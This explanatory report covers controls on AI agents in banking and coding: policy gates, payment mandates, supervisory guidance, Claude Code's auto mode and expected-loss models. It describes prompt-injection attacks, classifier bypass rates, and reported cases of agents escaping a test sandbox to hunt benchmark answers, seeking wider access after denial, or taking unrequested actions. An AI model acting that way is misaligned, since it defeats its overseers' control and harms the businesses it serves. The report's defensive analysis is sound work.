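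The best remedy is usually to replace the general tool with narrow ones. An agent that pays through a form with fields for payee and amount is much easier to control than one that clicks through the bank's website. However, someone has to build each narrow tool, and the agent can no longer handle jobs that nobody foresaw. Where it needs a command line, a sandbox can limit which files it changes, and backups can undo some of the damage, though restoring one may also erase legitimate work done since it was made.

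### When the user writes the rules

Most of these controls rely on the person who sets the policy to be honest. *AGATE*'s protection against a malicious user depends on a separate operator who decides what the user may do. If a fraudster sets up an agent, permits it to send unlimited email and tells it to send fake invoices to a thousand companies, the gate will authorise every message.

A company can require a second person to approve policy changes, so that a finance director can't raise a limit and then use it. This slows urgent changes. Where there is no honest second person, the control has to belong to an outsider, such as the bank, the email provider or the company that hosts the agent. Mao and colleagues suggest that people should have to prove their legal identity before deploying financial agents, and that hosting companies should monitor the agents' transactions for money laundering.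 Honest users would then lose some privacy, and some would have legitimate payments delayed. A fraudster could avoid the host's checks by running the agent on a private computer, although a bank would still see any payments through its accounts.

### Why money is an easy case

Banking suits authorisation controls unusually well. A payment has an amount, which a control can compare with a limit and add to a running total. The payment also leaves a record at another institution, and sometimes the sender can get the money back. Harms outside banking usually lack at least one of these features.

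| Harm | Amount to limit | Independent record | Reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment to the wrong account | Yes | Bank statement | Sometimes |
| Deleted file | Number of files, but not their importance | Backup, if there is one | Yes, with a backup |
| Leaked customer list | Number of records, but not the harm | Often none | No |
| Bad advice | No | Log of the conversation | Only before someone acts on it |

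Reversing an agent's actions requires support from its tools. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) proposes that tools declare how to reverse each action, who has the authority to do it, what it costs and how long it remains possible. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) describes a rollback that returns an agent to an earlier point and runs a compensating action for each thing it has done since. The paper calls this the most demanding of its six ways to interrupt an agent, because the tools have to supply the compensating actions. Finance departments already have some compensating actions, including refunds, credit notes and requests to recall a payment.

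Even payments don't always have these advantages. Mao and colleagues stress that many of the new payment systems for agents use blockchains, where transactions can be irreversible. A company that pays this way has to rely more on limits and on delays before the money leaves.

Trading is also harder to control than paying invoices, because many agents can cause a crash without any of them exceeding its limits. If they run on similar models, a fake news story could make them all sell at once. Mao and colleagues conclude that limits on each agent can't prevent this, and suggest that exchanges halt trading when prices move too sharply. A halt would also stop legitimate trades.

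## What happens when banks and software firms put these controls into daily use?

Large US banks have mostly responded to AI agents by keeping other people's agents out of customer accounts and limiting what their own agents can do. Many programmers using Anthropic's coding agent loosened or switched off its permission checks, and Anthropic then made automated review the default. There is still little public evidence of how much harm either approach prevents in daily use.

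### What banks do now

Some customers give an AI agent the username and password to their bank account. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that major US banks have detected such agents, and that some appeared to do things the customer hadn't asked for. Most banks require people to log in to their own accounts, so they treat these agents as unauthorised even when the customer agreed to their use. Morgan Stanley has begun blocking them, and JPMorgan, Bank of America and Citi are restricting them. Daly (2026), in *Why Major Banks Are Reining in Agentic AI*, also names Wells Fargo.

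Banks often can't tell whether an agent is acting on the customer's instructions, because an agent working for the customer and one working for a thief may log in with the same password. Most banks therefore allow, or are moving towards, read-only access, in which an agent can see transactions but can't move money. This prevents misdirected payments but not leaks of what the agent has read.

Several large and mid-sized US banks are also restricting the agents they built themselves, according to *Some U.S. banks tighten AI-agent controls on concern about models escaping safeguards* (2026), a Reuters report carried by BNN Bloomberg. The banks now give these agents fewer credentials and access to fewer systems. They also limit how long an agent can keep working, store passwords and records where it can't reach them, and plan how to carry on if they have to shut it down.

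The banks acted after experimental OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. The models were looking for the answers to a benchmark, according to the newsletter AI4FIs. OpenAI had weakened the models' safeguards for the test, but the incident made banks more cautious about adopting the latest models, one of Reuters' sources said.

Most of this comes from anonymous sources, who gave no figures for losses or for how much work the new limits block. A Morgan Stanley spokesperson told Mills that the bank had not seen rogue agents on its platforms.

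Agents under strict limits can still do important work. AI4FIs' *The 80 agent chain behind one loan* describes how the Singaporean bank DBS uses 70 to 80 agents to prepare credit memos for large corporate loans, a job that used to take a relationship manager days. DBS checks the work between stages and controls the agents with identity checks, policy rules and an emergency stop. A mistake in a memo could still contribute to a bad loan, but preparing a memo doesn't pay out any money.

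Chris Dimitriadis of ISACA, a professional association for auditors and security staff, told Daly that a company should reassess these controls when it changes an agent's model, instructions, tools or mandate. Testers should follow the agent's whole sequence of actions, including unexpected ones.

### Which rules are binding

Few of the documents supervisors published in 2026 create binding rules for agents. Most are guidance for examiners on what they might ask, or for banks on what their supervisor expects.

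The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, suggests in its framework for examiners that controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of a failure grow (OCC, 2026). It points out that a simple agent that can start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafts. This approach fits the case for authorisation controls because it ties the level of control to what an agent can do.

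Under the OCC's framework, a bank may write down which actions an agent can take, which systems it can use and when a person must review its work. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that none of this is an enforceable standard. But Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) notes that the OCC expects banks to operate safely and obey existing law. A bank therefore can't excuse an unlawful payment by saying there was no rule for agents.

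The Federal Reserve's 2026 guidance on model risk management does not cover agents. *What SR 26-2 means for banks deploying agentic AI*, an article by the software vendor Cutover, quotes the guidance's instruction that banks use their own risk management to choose controls for anything it doesn't cover.

Bank examiners ask about agents. Quartz (2026) reports that the OCC and the Federal Reserve discuss AI in every bank examination, including whether the bank can shut a system down and who can step in when one fails. As of June, they had not required specific practices. State agencies, which supervise about 79% of US banks, have a list of questions and risk tiers that their examiners may use (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*).

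Singapore's central bank, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), has gone further. Its guidelines apply to every financial institution and all kinds of AI, according to Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026). Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* reports that the parts on oversight take effect in October 2027 and those on controls over an AI system's life cycle in October 2028. An institution remains accountable for AI it buys from others, according to CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026). MAS can take a breach of its guidelines into account when it assesses an institution, though a breach is not in itself an offence.

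MAS also worked with companies on a white paper that comes much closer to describing a policy gate. Xinhua's *Singapore unveils safeguards framework for AI agents in finance* (2026) describes checkpoints that record an agent's proposed action and compare it with the agent's mandate and risk limits before it runs. Companies have tested the design in payments and other work, but it remains a proposal. Tan's *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* (2026) reports that MAS plans to consult the industry in 2027 on what further guidance on agents would be useful.

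The Bank of England and the European Central Bank are pressing banks to improve their plans for recovering from AI-related disruption, according to *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026). *After Human-in-the-Loop* (Shaping Tomorrow, 2026) reports that firms at the Bank of England's roundtables had doubts about human approval and wanted to rely more on testing, monitoring and limits on outcomes. These firms have a reason to prefer this approach because they would have to pay for the reviewers, but reviewing every action is also difficult.

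The EU has a binding rule that resembles AGATE's approval for one exact payment. Since 2019, the code that authenticates a customer's online payment has had to be tied to the amount and the payee, and it stops working if either changes. Some small and corporate payments are exempt. The rule is older than today's agents and doesn't cover how an agent chose the payee.

Standards bodies mostly offer advice. The US standards agency, NIST, includes segregation of duties in its general catalogue of security controls, and in August 2025 it proposed versions of the catalogue for single agents and for groups of agents. OWASP's AI security standard, AISVS, requires each approval to apply to one exact action, but the standard is binding on a company only if a contract or the company's own policy makes it so.

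| Source of the rule or advice | What it covers | Force |
|---|---|---|
| EU payment law | Customer approval tied to payee and amount | Binding, with exemptions |
| OCC framework | Questions about permitted actions, review and shutdown | Guide for examiners |
| MAS guidelines | Oversight, life-cycle controls and bought-in AI | Supervisory expectations, phased in from October 2027 |
| MAS and industry white paper | Checks on an action before it runs | Proposal |
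| NIST catalogue | General security controls, including segregation of duties | Binding on US federal agencies, voluntary for most companies |
| OWASP's AISVS | Approval of one exact action | Voluntary |

### How payment schemes record a user's permission

An agent that logs in with its user's password usually gets all of the user's authority. Payment companies are trying to replace this with permission for particular purchases.

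Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) records what a user has authorised in digitally signed statements called mandates. In the version that Google announced in 2025, a user who is present signs the exact basket and price. A user who wants the agent to buy something later signs the conditions in advance, such as running shoes for no more than $120. Others can check the signature and whether the purchase meets the conditions. If text on a web page leads the agent to try to spend $400, the agent can't change the mandate to allow it.

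Card networks use tokens, which are substitute card numbers that can carry restrictions. Mastercard and Visa both announced versions for agents in 2025, and Visa's lets cardholders set spending limits and conditions. The payments company Stripe has a token that works with only one seller, up to a set amount and until a set time. A thief could do much less with it than with an ordinary card number.

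These schemes could help banks with the agents they now block. Andrew Shikiar, who runs the FIDO Alliance, which sets login standards, told Daly that an agent should be able to identify a verified person who authorised it to do specific things. MAS is planning a common "know your agent" protocol for exchanging such information between customers' agents and financial institutions. MAS's chief has warned customers not to give agents their login details until banks have safeguards like this, according to Goh (2026), in *Don’t give AI agents your financial accounts login details*.

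An agent can make a bad purchase under a valid mandate. If the user authorised any running shoes under $120, the agent could send $119 to a fake shop. A mandate that named the shop would prevent this, but the agent could no longer look elsewhere for a better price. The mandate also has to contain limits, which one of AP2's sample shopping agents left out.

### A business account with permission tiers

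Meow, a company that offers business bank accounts, lets customers give each agent one of three levels of permission, which Arvanaghi (2026) describes in *Meow's AI Agent Banking Security Architecture*.

| Level | What the agent can do | When a transfer goes through |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | See balances, transactions and statements | Never |
| Request-to-spend (default) | Also prepare transfers and send invoices | After a person approves it, if the approval policy is on |
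| Full autonomy | The same | Immediately |

The approval policy is a separate setting that is on by default. A company that switched it off would lose the protection even if its agent stayed at the "request" level.

Arvanaghi gives the example of an invoice with a planted instruction to send $50,000 to an unfamiliar account. At the default level, the agent prepares the transfer and Meow holds it. The approver notices the strange recipient, the unusual amount or the missing purchase order, and rejects the transfer. This is Meow's illustration, not a test result, and it assumes that the approver is attentive, though most of the testers in Anthropic's experiment were not.

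Each agent has its own key, so a company can cut off its accounts-payable agent without stopping its bookkeeping agent. Revoking a key works immediately, but it won't bring back money that an agent with full autonomy has already sent. Arvanaghi describes spending limits for cards but no cumulative limit for transfers, so a company that chose full autonomy would need to get one elsewhere to cap its losses.

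Arvanaghi recommends testing an agent with planted instructions in invoices and emails before giving it full autonomy. This is sensible, but even if the agent handled 60 test invoices without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 5%, by the statistical rule of three. The test also couldn't cover attacks nobody had thought of.

### When users remove the checks

Programmers often get tired of approving an agent's commands and find ways to stop the prompts. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written at least one rule that lets the agent run certain commands without asking. The share was growing by about one percentage point a week.

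Some of these rules are narrow, such as one that lets the agent run a particular test. But 5% of users had a rule that allowed any command, and another 43% had one that allowed programs such as Python, which is nearly as broad because a Python program can delete files or send data out. It is unclear whether these are shares of all active users or only of those who wrote rules, so between about 24% and 48% of active users had a rule that removed most of the protection.

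A quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that bypasses permission checks altogether. Some of these may have run on isolated machines where the agent could do little damage, but Anthropic gives no breakdown. The software company Gusto reportedly switched to automated review because constant prompts were leading its engineers to bypass the checks.

Bank staff who borrow a colleague's password to get round a strict rule are doing something similar. The programmers could get round their rules more easily because the product let them change the rules themselves. A company can prevent such changes by having an administrator set the rules, but staff who find a rule unworkable may then switch to another tool, so the company also has to keep interruptions tolerable.

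Anthropic's auto mode sets aside rules that would let the agent run almost anything, so the classifier still checks the commands those rules would have allowed. Narrower rules still apply. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, and the agent can't make progress, auto mode goes back to asking the user.

### Does automated review get more work done?

Anthropic reports that among Team and Enterprise customers, users of auto mode complete about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes). That would be a big gain, and it makes sense that an agent gets more done when it doesn't have to wait for someone to click "approve".

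However, the figure is weak evidence that auto mode caused the gain. Anthropic doesn't explain how it made the comparison, and the programmers who chose auto mode may already have been using agents more heavily. Pull requests also vary in size, and an agent could produce more of them by splitting up the same work. A better test would randomly assign programmers to auto mode or manual approval, then measure the finished work, the errors and the time spent fixing them.

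Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged for review. In 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode, the agent took a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. "Serious" meant damage on the scale of deleting rows from a live database.

This is encouraging because it concerns real work rather than a test. But a model graded the sessions, and because users chose their own mode, the two groups may have been doing different jobs. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so they don't show how often harm occurred across all sessions. If the safety systems flagged more harmless sessions in auto mode, for example, that alone would make auto mode look safer.

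At Gusto, about 10% of sessions since mid-May included at least one denial. Anthropic presents this as a sign that the classifier is useful and doesn't slow legitimate work, but someone would have to check how many of the denials were correct before the figure could support either claim.

### What an approval queue costs

A company that pays suppliers can't rely on automated review alone for its riskiest payments, so it needs to decide how many to send to a person. Suppose its agents prepare 400 payments a day, and the policy gate sends 10% of them to a person for approval. If each review takes three minutes, the 40 reviews take two hours of staff time. At $50 an hour, this costs $100 a day, or $25,000 over 250 working days.

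The company might respond to a fraud by sending more payments for review. It then has to pay for more staff time or give each payment less attention.

| Share sent for review | Payments a day | Staff time at three minutes each | Time per payment if staff have only two hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 | 1 hour | 6 minutes |
| 10% | 40 | 2 hours | 3 minutes |
| 25% | 100 | 5 hours | 72 seconds |
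| 50% | 200 | 10 hours | 36 seconds |
| 100% | 400 | 20 hours | 18 seconds |

Reviewing everything properly would take two and a half full-time employees and cost $250,000 a year. If the company didn't hire anyone, reviewers would have 18 seconds per payment. That is enough to read a one-line description and click a button, but not to compare the invoice with the order and the delivery record.

Which payments a person reviews matters more than how many. Suppose 10 of the 10,000 payments made in 25 working days are fraudulent. A rule that picks out new suppliers and changed account numbers might send 1,000 payments for review, including eight of the frauds. Reviewing every payment would put all 10 frauds in front of a person, but it would catch more fraud only if reviewers stayed more than 80% as good at spotting it with ten times as many payments to check.

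Reviewing every payment might catch fewer frauds than the selective rule. If reviewers' attention fell as much as it did among Anthropic's testers, whose catch rate for bad actions dropped from 17% to 5%, they would catch about 1.4 frauds under the selective rule and 0.5 by reviewing everything. Real accountants may do much better, and the company could split the work among ten people so that nobody had more than 40 payments a day. But each would then see only one fraud in 25 days on average, compared with eight for a single reviewer under the selective rule, and it is hard to stay alert for something that rare.

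If the gate wrongly held 11.1% of genuine payments, the false denial rate in Jing's test, it would add about 44 payments a day to the review queue and more than double the reviewers' work.

An attacker could also fill the queue on purpose. Sixty fake invoices from new suppliers would add three hours of reviews, and the attacker might hope that a tired reviewer approves one. The company should therefore never release an unreviewed payment automatically at the end of the day. Some genuine suppliers would get their money late, so the company needs someone who can take over reviews on a busy day.

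## What does refusal add once the controls are in place?

Once a company tightly caps losses on payments, refusal adds little protection against fraud. It matters much more for harms that no cap covers, such as a leak of customer records. A well-trained agent is also less likely to try to get around the controls.

How much a company should rely on refusal depends on how far the company can trust the model's judgement, and people who work on agent security disagree about that.

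### Presuming the model is compromised

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) warns about agents that combine access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with outsiders. An attacker can plant instructions in the untrusted content that make the agent send out the private data. If the agent lacks any one of the three, this kind of theft fails even when the model follows the planted instructions.

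In March 2026, Willison also remained unconvinced by protections that are themselves AI models, because they are "non-deterministic by nature". Such a model may accept an attack that it previously rejected, while a rule that limits payments to registered accounts produces the same result every time.

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) turns this view into a design principle. Once an agent has read untrusted text, the system should make it impossible for that text to trigger an action with serious consequences. The paper describes six designs that aim to do this, each of which gives up some flexibility. In the strictest, the model picks an action from a fixed list and never sees the result. This would not work for paying invoices, because the agent has to read them. In another, the agent fixes its list of tool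 calls before it reads anything untrusted, much as CaMeL does.

*Inside the lethal trifecta*, by McKerchar of the security company Sophos, compares this approach to how companies deal with malware. About ten years ago, security teams stopped expecting to block all malware and began to limit what an infected computer could reach. McKerchar thinks they should now assume that attackers will take over the language model too.

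An attack in August 2026 supports this view. Anthropic had just made auto mode the default, after no planted instruction got past it in the July evaluation. The security researcher Johann Rehberger then reported an attack that worked about 80% of the time. In a few runs the agent noticed the malicious program and tried to stop it, but auto mode blocked the agent's command. In *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, Willison (2026) agrees with Rehberger that a sandbox is the only safe way to run an agent that might attract attackers.

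A sandbox can't stop an agent from misusing the tools it needs for its job. McKerchar reports that no mainstream agent product had adopted CaMeL or similar designs by May 2026, and that some pilot projects failed because the agents were too restricted to be useful.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) gives developers a simple version of this approach. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of three properties: it processes untrustworthy inputs, has access to sensitive systems or private data, and can change things or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three shouldn't act without supervision by a person or "another reliable means of validation".

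The accounts-payable agent reads untrusted invoices, has access to the payment system and can make payments. The company could let it read invoices only from trusted senders, but a fraudster may control a supplier's mailbox. The agent also needs access to the payment system to do its job. The remaining option is to restrict what it can change, for example by letting it pay only registered suppliers and having a person approve everything else.

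In *New prompt injection papers*, Willison (2025) objected that Meta's diagram labelled an agent "safe" if it could read untrusted input and change things but had no access to private data, even though such an agent can still do damage. Meta accepted the criticism and revised the diagram. Meta also warns that its rule doesn't protect against an agent's mistakes, and that a design can satisfy the rule and still fail if a user blindly confirms a warning.

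Meta intends the rule to apply only until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection. Part of its disagreement with people who rely on refusal is therefore about when refusal becomes reliable enough.

### Trusting judgement over fixed rules

Anthropic argues for automated review largely by pointing to the weaknesses of the alternatives. It describes sandboxes as safe but hard to maintain, because someone has to configure each new capability and anything that needs network access breaks the isolation. People get tired of approving actions, and in Anthropic's experiment they approved about six in seven dangerous commands.

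A reviewing model can also compare an action with what the user asked for. In one case at Anthropic, someone asked an agent to set up read-only access to billing data, and the agent chose a role with full administrative control. In another, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive, so it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. Anthropic reports that auto mode blocked both actions. A fixed rule could easily have blocked the second, but it might have allowed the first if the agent's job included assigning roles.

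Reviewing models can also improve. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, spent two weeks attacking auto mode's classifier, and Anthropic then gave the classifier more information about the systems it protects. The share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks that Anthropic never saw, the updated classifier caught about half of those the earlier version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught.

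Judgement can also help when an action breaks no limit. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) describes an invoice agent that notices a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it so it can keep working. The supplier and the amount may be within its limits, but nobody asked it to sign a contract. An employee would probably recognise this as a new commitment and ask someone, and a well-trained model might do the same. OpenAI recommends permissions tied to the task and a separate approval for new commitments, rather than relying on the model to ask.

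The two camps partly agree. Willison accepts that auto mode is safer than asking people to approve an action every few steps, but points out that it would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands. Anthropic says that switching to auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who already reviews every action carefully.

### Using both

Jing argues that rules and models fail in different ways. A rule can miss a dangerous command in unfamiliar wording, while a model may identify what the command does. Text that sounds like permission can influence a model but has no effect on a rule. Jing suggests using models for questions of context and having fixed rules override them on anything the rules can list.

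Jing didn't test this combination, and the test results support it only weakly. The models should have had an advantage over rules on disguised operations, but they permitted nearly all of them. However, that score counts requests for approval as permission.

Suresh and Gao's tests of AgentCap are better evidence that the model matters. With the same controls in place, some attacks succeeded against GPT-4o but none succeeded against GPT-5.4. The two models also differ in ways other than how well they refuse, so refusal may not explain the difference in results.

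Training can also protect the controls by making agents less likely to look for ways around them. McKerchar notes that agents have escaped from sandboxes, sometimes because they couldn't finish a task inside. When Jing asked a confined agent to carry out an operation that the sandbox had denied, the agent tried on its own initiative to get wider access. It failed because nobody was there to approve the request. Controls that stop a confused agent may not stop a capable one that is trying to get around them.

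### Expected losses from payment fraud

Suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts on the accounts-payable agent in one week. If each has a 0.09% chance of success against an agent with refusal training, there is a 59% chance that at least one works. Suppose also that an agent without this training falls for every attempt, and that with no controls, one success empties the $2,000,000 account. With the $2,000 daily cap on payments to new payees and a weekly check, the company can lose at most $14,000.

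| Protection | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| Neither | $2,000,000 |
| Refusal alone | About $1.19 million |
| Ceiling alone | At most $14,000 |
| Both | About $8,300 |

Adding refusal saves the company about $5,700 on average if it already has the ceiling, while adding the ceiling saves about $1.18 million if it already has refusal. Relying on refusal alone is also riskier than the average suggests, because the company has a 41% chance of losing nothing and a 59% chance of losing everything in the account.

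Over the plausible range for the 0.09% rate, the expected loss is about $220,000 to $1.9 million with refusal alone, and about $1,500 to $13,400 with both refusal and the ceiling. The ceiling reduces the expected loss much more than refusal does throughout that range.

For inflated invoices from existing suppliers, where the ceiling is $140,000, adding refusal would cut the expected loss to about $83,000.

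Refusal is worth more if the attacks continue for a year, because the ceiling only limits the loss in each week. With the ceiling alone, an agent that falls for every attack could lose $14,000 a week, or $728,000 over the year, if the company kept restarting it without fixing the problem. With refusal as well, 1,000 attempts spread over the year would produce 0.9 successes on average. Even if each success cost the full $14,000, the expected loss would be $12,600.

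### Expected losses from a leak

Now suppose the attackers want the company's customer records, and one or more leaks would cost the company $2,000,000 in total. The payment ceiling does not reduce this loss, so the expected loss is $2,000,000 with the ceiling alone and about $1.19 million with refusal, with or without the ceiling.

If attackers made 20 attempts instead of 1,000, refusal would cut the expected loss to about $36,000. Refusal could therefore prevent most of the expected harm from leaks at a company that attackers rarely target.

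Other controls can help, such as a gate that checks outgoing messages. If the gate blocked 90% of the leaks a fooled agent attempts, it would barely help on its own against 1,000 attempts, because about 100 would get through and one is enough. Combined with refusal, it would cut the chance of a leak from 59% to 8.6%, and the expected loss to about $172,000.

This assumes that each attempt has an independent 10% chance of getting past the gate. An attacker who found a gap could keep using it, so the real benefit would probably be smaller. The gate also has to cover every route by which the agent could disclose data. In OpenAI's example, an agent reads sensitive customer cases and drafts replies. Even if a person approves each reply before it goes out, the agent still has access to the records and could disclose them by another permitted route.

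### Banks use judgement as well

Banks don't always treat a valid authorisation as enough reason to pay. In 2009, the investment bank Daiwa held $204 million for Singularis, a company that managed the personal assets of Maan Al Sanea. Al Sanea had sole signing power over the company's accounts and told Daiwa to pay the money to third parties. Daiwa did so, and Singularis could no longer pay its creditors.

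The courts held Daiwa liable for following instructions from Al Sanea, Singularis's authorised signatory, who was defrauding the company. The UK Supreme Court's *Press Summary of Singularis Holdings Ltd v Daiwa Capital Markets Europe Ltd* (2019) explains that a bank must not carry out an order if it knows the order is dishonest, ignores obvious dishonesty or recklessly fails to make inquiries. The courts reduced the damages by 25% because Singularis was partly at fault, which left Daiwa owing about $153 million.

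A policy gate that checked only Al Sanea's permissions would also have wrongly approved the payments. Daiwa's head of compliance had warned colleagues to take care with payments from the account, but the trial judge found that everyone assumed someone else was looking into them.

Later rulings narrowed the duty. Fraudsters persuaded Fiona Philipp to send £700,000 from her Barclays account to the United Arab Emirates. Barclays phoned her before each of the two payments, and she confirmed both. In *Philipp v Barclays Bank UK PLC* (2023), Lord Leggatt ruled for a unanimous Supreme Court that when a customer clearly authorises a payment, the bank must make it promptly and needn't consider whether it is wise.

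The duty to inquire still applies when someone else gives the instruction on the customer's behalf. As Leggatt explains, permission to act for someone covers only honest acts in that person's interests. A bank with reasonable grounds to suspect that a signatory is defrauding the customer must therefore check before it pays.

Courts have limited claims in other ways too. Bushell's *High Court applies scope of duty principle to limit damages claimed* describes a ruling that restricted what a company could recover for a breach. In *Moorwand v Hamblin* (2026), fraud victims sued a payment provider in the name of the company the fraudsters had set up. According to Simmons & Simmons' *Court of Appeal reinstates decision of no breach of Quincecare duty*, the claim failed because nothing had put the provider on inquiry. Irwin Mitchell's *Quincecare, APP Fraud and the Search for a Remedy* says the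 case leaves open how the duty applies to modern payment systems.

An accounts-payable agent acts for a company, which makes it more like Al Sanea than Fiona Philipp. But these rulings concern people, and a court might treat the agent's instruction as the company's own. The bank would then have no duty to question a clear instruction, so the company should have a person or system of its own to question it.

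The law requires a bank that suspects something is wrong to ask about it, and this is also a sensible model for an agent. When an agent is wrong about an odd invoice, it does less harm by holding the invoice and asking the manager than by refusing to pay.

### Does either one make people careless?

Strong controls might lead developers to neglect the model. If the controls will limit the damage anyway, a company has less reason to pay for a model that resists manipulation, or to test the next version.

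The evidence on what refusal adds is indirect. For a test, OpenAI had deliberately weakened the safeguards on the models that broke into Hugging Face, so the incident is stronger evidence that relying on containment is dangerous than that OpenAI was careless.

Carelessness about the model would also add little to the company's expected loss in the payment example. If the company switched to GPT-5.6 Sol, against which 19% of attacks succeeded in the July test, at least one of the 1,000 attempts would almost certainly succeed, but the ceiling would keep the expected loss to at most $14,000, up from $8,300. The same switch would raise the expected loss from a leak by about $800,000, so the objection is much stronger for agents that handle sensitive information.

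A well-behaved model could instead make people careless about the controls. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have bypassed permission checks or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands. Users approved 93% of permission prompts in an earlier Anthropic report and 97% by August 2026. They may trust better models more, but they may also just dislike interruptions, and better models may propose fewer bad commands.

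If a company removed the ceiling because its agent had never paid a fraudster, its expected loss would rise from $8,300 to $1.19 million. That increase is about 200 times as large as the one from switching to the weaker model.

A good model can also hide a broken control. If the agent almost never proposes a harmful payment, it's hard to tell whether the gate would block one. In Jing's system, a bug that let an agent reuse an approval looked like a passed test until Jing tried to reuse one. Another bug made two kinds of request fail every time, which looked like strictness because the system recorded the failures as denials.

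A company can guard against both kinds of carelessness by testing the model and the controls separately. It can test the model by running planted instructions against the agent in an isolated copy of its systems with the gate switched off, then test the controls by sending harmful tool calls straight to the gate, as in the *Bounded Agents* test. The company needs to repeat both tests whenever it changes the model or the rules.
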